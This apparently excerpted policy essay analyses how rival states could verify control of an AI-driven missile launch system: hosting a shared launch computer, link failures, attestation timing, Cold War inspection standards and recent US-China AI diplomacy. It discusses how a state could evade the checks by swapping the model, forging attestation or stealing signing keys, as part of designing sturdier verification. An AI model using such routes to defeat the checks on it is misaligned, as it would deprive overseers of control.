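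Upgrades caused more trouble, because every member had to approve a new sensor. The United States had supported the change from film to digital cameras, according to The Aviationist's *Analysing U.S. Departure From The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), but Russia had a digital camera ready first, in 2013. The Russian ministry said American experts then withheld approval for eight months without explaining why. In September 2018, the United States was the only one of 23 states to refuse to certify another Russian plane with a digital camera. It gave no reason and reversed its decision eight days later, according to Reif's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (2018).

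A and B would face this problem with every software patch. If B could block a patch for eight months, it could keep open a flaw that it knew how to exploit. The two states could set a deadline, after which a patch takes effect unless B has named a technical fault. They could also exempt any change to the blocking program that only adds a condition for firing, since such a change can't make a first strike easier.

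Political disputes ended American and Russian participation in the Open Skies Treaty. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily militarised territory between Poland and Lithuania, and along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii. The dispute over Georgia stopped all regular flights in 2018. The United States left in November 2020, after six months' notice, and Russia began its own withdrawal in 2021. Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, attributes Russia's withdrawal partly to a fear that Washington would still get pictures of Russia from its NATO allies.

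### Three places for the machine

A and B could use a data centre in a third country, a jointly guarded hall in A, or two copies of the system, one in each state, that must agree before any missile fires. They might divide the work like this:

| | Third country | Hall in A | A copy in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds it | Neutral contractors, watched by A and B | A builds the shell, both states the inner room | Each state builds its own |
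| Guards it | Neutral police outside, A and B inside | A's soldiers outside, A and B inside | Each state guards its own |
| Powers it | Neutral grid and generators | A's grid and generators | Each state powers its own |
| Patches it | A, with B's signature | A, with B's signature | Both, at the same moment |
| Can switch it off | The neutral state | A by force, B's guards by sabotage | Either state, by not answering |

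All three also depend on the lock inside each missile, which would have to accept only orders signed by the shared system.

If the computer is in a neutral third country, A can't secretly alter it without getting past the guards or recruiting them. But the neutral country can always switch it off, because it controls the ground, the power lines and the cables. Generators would only keep it running for a while. In a crisis, B might find it easier to threaten the neutral country's trade than to fight A, and the neutral country could demand favours from both sides.

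The host country might also feel obliged to shut the data centre down. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war forbids warring states to set up equipment on neutral soil for communicating with their forces, and forbids neutral states to allow it. Lawyers could argue over whether a data centre counts as such equipment, but a government that wanted to stay out of the war would have a good reason to close it. In 2022, Switzerland cited its neutrality when it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition to Ukraine.

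Neutral status doesn't stop an army either. Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 despite a treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality. B could bomb the site, though it would then be attacking a second country.

If the hall were in A, B's guards couldn't hold off A's army, but they could raise the alarm, so A could no longer swap the policy in secret. If the machine's enclosure erased the signing key during a break-in, A would capture a computer that could no longer order a launch.

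This protection also gives B a way to disarm A, because a guard with a hammer could set off the enclosure and disable all 1,000 launchers minutes before B attacked. A could build three such halls and let any one authorise a launch, so B would have to disable all three at once. But B would then have three sites to guard, and a successful swap at any one would be enough for A to cheat.

B should also worry about who constructs the building. In the 1980s, the United States found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow.

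Guards can spy, and the other side can recruit them. B's guards would see when extra officers arrived at night, even if they never saw a screen. A could bribe or blackmail B's guards. In 1987, a court-martial convicted Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the US embassy in Moscow, of passing secrets to the KGB. Mixed teams, short postings and a ban on personal devices would reduce the risk.

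Rivals can share guard duty for a long time when little is at stake. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union took monthly turns guarding Spandau Prison in Berlin until 1987, but none of them depended on the prison for defence.

In split operation, states A and B each run a copy of the published policy on their own computer. Both copies receive the same radar data, and the missile's lock opens only if both sign the same order. Neither state has to trust the other's chips. But the design is unworkable for A's defence, because B sees everything A's radars detect and can block A's retaliation by switching off its own copy.

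A neutral state could run a third copy, and signatures from any two copies would be enough to fire. If each copy works 99% of the time and they fail independently, two copies are both available about 98% of the time, while at least two of three are available 99.97% of the time. But in a war with B, A would have to assume that B's copy was off, so A would need the neutral state's signature for every launch. B would also have to trust the neutral state never to help A strike first.

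### When the link fails

Distance alone adds little delay. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through a fibre-optic cable, and about a quarter of a second through a high-orbit satellite. Losing the connection is much worse. Two telecoms cables in the Baltic Sea broke within about a day of each other in November 2024, and repairs took about ten days. B could cut A's cables and jam its satellite links.

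The two states have to decide in advance what A's launchers do when they can't reach the shared machine. If the launchers hold fire, B can disable them by cutting the link. If they switch to a local computer, A can cut the link itself to avoid using the shared machine.

A waiting period would help with both problems. Suppose the launchers wait six hours after losing contact, then follow a local copy of the policy, still subject to the blocking program on the joint board. If A cuts the link to prepare a first strike, B gets six hours' warning. If B cuts it and then destroys 10% of A's remaining launchers every hour, A still has about 530 of its 1,000 launchers after six hours. That may be enough to deter B. If B could destroy nearly all of them in the first hour, A couldn't accept the delay.

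After six hours, B relies on the joint board again. The remote machine therefore can't replace the board, but it makes a surprise attack harder.

### Decisions that can wait

Shared control suits decisions that can wait for hours or days. The shared machine could approve a new version of the policy, raise the alert level, or start the 72-hour countdown for an emergency override. If the link failed during one of these steps, A could usually wait for a repair. Retaliation can also wait if enough launchers will survive.

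Missile-defence AI has to run on local hardware because it can't rely on a remote link. A supersonic missile flying at 900 metres per second covers 27 kilometres in 30 seconds. The defenders could tolerate a half-second satellite round trip, but they could lose a ship if the link were jammed for 30 seconds. A would therefore want these systems left out of the arrangement. B could agree if the interceptors couldn't reach its territory. Some air-defence missiles can also hit targets on the ground, as Russia has done with S-300s fired at Ukrainian cities, so B would need to check this.

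### Recent proposals and one demonstration

The most developed recent proposal, in Harack's *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026), uses a shared site only to check records. The site is a "secure neutral data center" that both sides oversee. The state being checked runs its AI at home, on hardware that produces a cryptographic commitment to each computation, much like a hash. It later brings the data to the neutral site, where the commitments show whether the data is genuine. The site then tests whether the computation followed the rules and releases only the result of that test.

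For the launchers, this would mean rerunning last month's decisions in a hall that neither state controls alone. State A wouldn't depend on a foreign link during a war, and State B wouldn't see A's radar data. But like any later rerun, this one couldn't stop a launch, and B would still have to trust the hardware at A's bases to commit to an accurate record of what happened.

Harack cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing that data to each other. Harack thinks this could work at scale today for commercial models, using confidential computing (computing inside TEEs). For state secrets, Harack warns that it "might be foolhardy" to bet against a great power that tried hard to break the current technology. All three organisations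 wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it doesn't show what would happen if one of them cheated.

Harack's colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative call themselves cautious optimists. They think a scalable system for highly sensitive work may take "a few years of intense effort" and serious investment in data-centre security. Wasil, Reed and colleagues are more guarded in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They point out that data-centre inspections need the host's permission and may seem to intrude on its sovereignty, and that hardware-based methods may need more research and lack a record in real use.

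Altmann expects armed forces to refuse software inspections, and they would have even more reason to refuse foreign guards beside a launch computer. Checking old records in a neutral hall requires a much smaller concession, and A and B could try it first on recordings from a training exercise, with no missiles connected.

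## How much certainty is enough: adequate and effective verification

State B's checks can't make it certain that State A's published policy controls the launchers, so B has to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision over nuclear tests and failed to agree in 1963.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003).

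Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev usually offered three inspections, and in late 1961 his government withdrew that offer. In December 1962 he again offered two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean and his Soviet counterpart had talked informally, without an interpreter. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* dates the American reduction to seven inspections to February 1963. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but in July Khrushchev refused all inspections. The treaty their governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left underground tests legal.

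Neither seven nor three inspections a year would have come close to certainty. The American figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year, so seven random inspections would have had a 7% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and three would have had a 3% chance. Inspectors could have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors. An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Even at the time, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* suggested that better seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted.

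The number of inspections wasn't the only obstacle. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, told Soviet negotiators that a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Khrushchev also had a reason to resist inspections that was unrelated to secret tests. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

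### Adequate and effective

According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), American officials during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence that the United States could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Defense Secretary Harold Brown used much the same test when he defended the SALT II treaty in 1979, asking whether the United States could identify cheating on a scale that posed a significant risk, and do so in time to respond.

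The Reagan administration thought this standard too weak. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break treaty terms even when it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring such violations would harm the United States politically. They therefore proposed a standard of "effective" verification, which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response.

But in 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, defined effective verification almost as Brown had defined adequate verification. It meant that the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviets its benefit. Testifying on the INF Treaty, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence". Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition in 1992 and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

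Judging by these statements, the military test hardly changed. The two standards differed in substance on small violations, but their other differences were mostly political. Woolf also finds that they seemed quite similar in practice, particularly when officials defended a treaty before the Senate.

The verification methods changed much more. The SALT agreements relied on satellites and other equipment outside the rival's territory, while the INF and START treaties sent in inspectors. American officials imagined elaborate ways the Soviets might cheat and asked for monitoring that would expose each one. They asked for less monitoring as they became less suspicious. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. B fears a surprise attack, so it has reason to ask for at least as much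 monitoring as Reagan's officials did.

### What counts as significant in software

To apply Nitze's test, B first has to define what counts as a militarily significant violation. The size of a change to A's software doesn't reliably indicate its military significance. A could rewrite 10,000 lines of a display program harmlessly, or make the policy fire first by altering one threshold.

Defining the violation by its effect makes more sense. A departure from the disclosed procedure is militarily significant if it would let A fire first with enough missiles to gain an advantage that B couldn't reverse. How many missiles that takes depends on B's forces. Suppose B could absorb an attack by 100 missiles and still fight on equal terms. A could then start a war with ten altered launchers but probably wouldn't win it, whereas it might with 300.

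Even so, ten altered launchers should worry B more than ten hidden missiles. A state with ten hidden missiles would have to build another 290, and might get caught while doing so. If A has loaded a forbidden policy onto ten launchers without B noticing, it may be able to load it onto the other 990 the same afternoon. B should therefore treat any secret means of bypassing the checks as significant even before A uses it, whether it is a stolen signing key or a cable around the circuit board that A and B designed together. Doing so also gives B more time, because A might need months to extract keys or rewire launchers.

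### Minutes against months

Nitze's test can be written as a comparison of times. Let *x* be the time between A's first forbidden step and the moment it has gained its advantage. Let *d* be the time B takes to detect that step, and *r* the time B then needs to respond. The check passes if

*d* + *r* < *x*.

In the Cold War, *x* was usually long, because a state had to build extra missiles, deploy them and train crews. A rival that noticed after six months could often still respond. If A needs five minutes to load another model and its missiles need ten minutes to reach their targets, *x* is 15 minutes.

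Annual inspection fails this test because even a surprise visit would help only if an inspector happened to be at the launcher during those 15 minutes. Sealed records also fail because nobody opens them until months after the attack.

Continuous attestation comes closer. If B challenges every launcher once a minute, and A hasn't stolen the signing keys, B learns of the swap about 14 minutes before impact. That might be enough time to warn its air defences and get some aircraft off the ground, but not to move its fleet.

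B might also be tempted to fire first if a check failed. But 1,000 launchers would answer 1.44 million challenges a day, so even if one in a million failed for innocent reasons, B would get more than one false alarm a day on average. If B fired in response to one, the check would have caused a war.

The joint board avoids this problem because it blocks the launch automatically when attestation fails, so *r* is close to zero and B doesn't have to attack anyone. To cheat, A would have to defeat the board or forge the attestation, so B needs to know how long that would take and whether B would notice.

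### How the test can be rescued

A and B could make the launchers slow to alter. Suppose the board and the missile's lock are sealed inside the canister, so that a crew needs two days to open a canister and replace both, and A has 50 trained crews. B needs two days to notice the work and two more to disperse its forces. In those four days, A can alter 100 launchers, which is the most B can absorb.

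This delay would slow repairs too. If the boards had a fault, A would need 40 days to repair all 1,000. The calculation also depends on B knowing how many crews A has, because with 500 crews A could alter every launcher in the same four days.

B could instead make a first strike less valuable, for example by putting more of its missiles on submarines that A can't find. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, where honest cooperation is worth 3 to A, B needs a 98% chance of detecting a swap if a successful first strike is worth 100. If B's surviving forces reduce that value to 3.5, a 20% chance is enough. B can do this without A's permission or access to A's computers. But submarines are expensive, and A may see the extra missiles at sea as preparation for an attack.

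Another option is to choose promises whose breach is visible when the system is used. A promise that a human will order every drone strike suits this approach better than a promise never to fire first, because a single breach gains the violator little. B would see a breach of the promise never to fire first only when the missiles were already flying.

A promise can also concern a step that A must take before an attack. A might agree to store its missiles several hours' drive from the launchers, so that B's satellites could see trucks moving before a surprise attack. But A would then be slower to defend its coast.

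### Whether an imperfect check is better than none

Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an "imperfect" inspection system for the test ban because he thought it would discourage cheating enough. Kennedy's officials likewise treated eight to ten inspections as enough to deter the Soviets. As Burr and Montford recount, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, thought the United States would be in more danger without a ban than with one, even if the inspections left some risk.

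Checks can also deter cheating by making it less worthwhile. Woolf points out that a state that has to hide its weapons pays for the concealment and may have less confidence in their military value. A would have this problem too, because it couldn't rehearse a forbidden policy on its launchers without risking discovery. It might have to start a war with software its crews had never used in the field.

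*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI development. It recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let states close the gaps quickly once they had the political will. It suggests that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That conclusion concerns projects using thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a forbidden policy in one launcher.

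Opponents of the test ban thought imperfect checks were dangerous. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system, and the physicist Edward Teller argued that the possibility of secret underground tests made a complete ban unworkable. According to Woolf, many later critics of arms control believed the United States lacked either the military means or the political will to respond to Soviet violations, so a treaty would harm the country no matter how closely it monitored Soviet compliance.

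False assurance could be worse than none if it led B to relax its defenses. If every launcher passed attestation for five years, B's government might cut patrols and leave aircraft outside their shelters. A would then gain far more from a first strike than it would have before the agreement.

Suppose a check catches half of all swaps. If B keeps its defences strong and a successful first strike is worth 3.5 to A, swapping earns A 2.25 on average, less than the 3 it gets from honesty, so the check deters A. If B relaxes its defences and the strike is worth 100, swapping earns 50.5 on average and the same check fails to deter A. An imperfect check can therefore help B, but only if B doesn't use it to justify cutting the defences that make it sufficient.

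The critics' point about weak responses also matters, because A has little to fear from detection if B does nothing. The article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. For instance, A and B could agree that if B finds one altered board, it may inspect 100 more launchers within two days and keep its forces on alert until those inspections are finished.

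### Where diplomacy stands

Even the older practice of verifying nuclear arms is in poor shape. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that the pandemic halted them in 2020 and the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further. The treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits.

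On November 19, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. It also raises the more ambitious idea of a voluntary cap of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the limit in New START.

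The US-China AI dialogue announced in September is similarly modest. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first proposed an alert system for AI incidents, he presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). On November 10, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). An alert channel depends on each government reporting its own incidents. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting by AI developers doesn't replace external verification.

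The promise of human control that followed in Shenzhen is too vague for Nitze's test. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. Until the two governments agree which actions are major and what a human must do, they can't define a violation, let alone a militarily significant one. Trump also told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports.

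Researchers have gone further than their governments. On November 24, a group that included Chinese and American scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how the two countries could verify shared AI safety commitments. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check, and group the methods into three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and call for more research and testing, including work on how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust.

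Safety commitments for civilian AI are probably a more realistic place to start verification than missile launchers. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, faces severe political challenges. The War on the Rocks article considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. Such an agreement would more easily pass Nitze's test, because a large run can last for months and a monitor that noticed an undeclared one after a week could still respond.

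That agreement would still expose some secrets. According to the article, a series of seemingly harmless compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and better AI would extract more from the same data. Each government would therefore have to consider what its rival might learn from the reports years later, as well as when they were sent.
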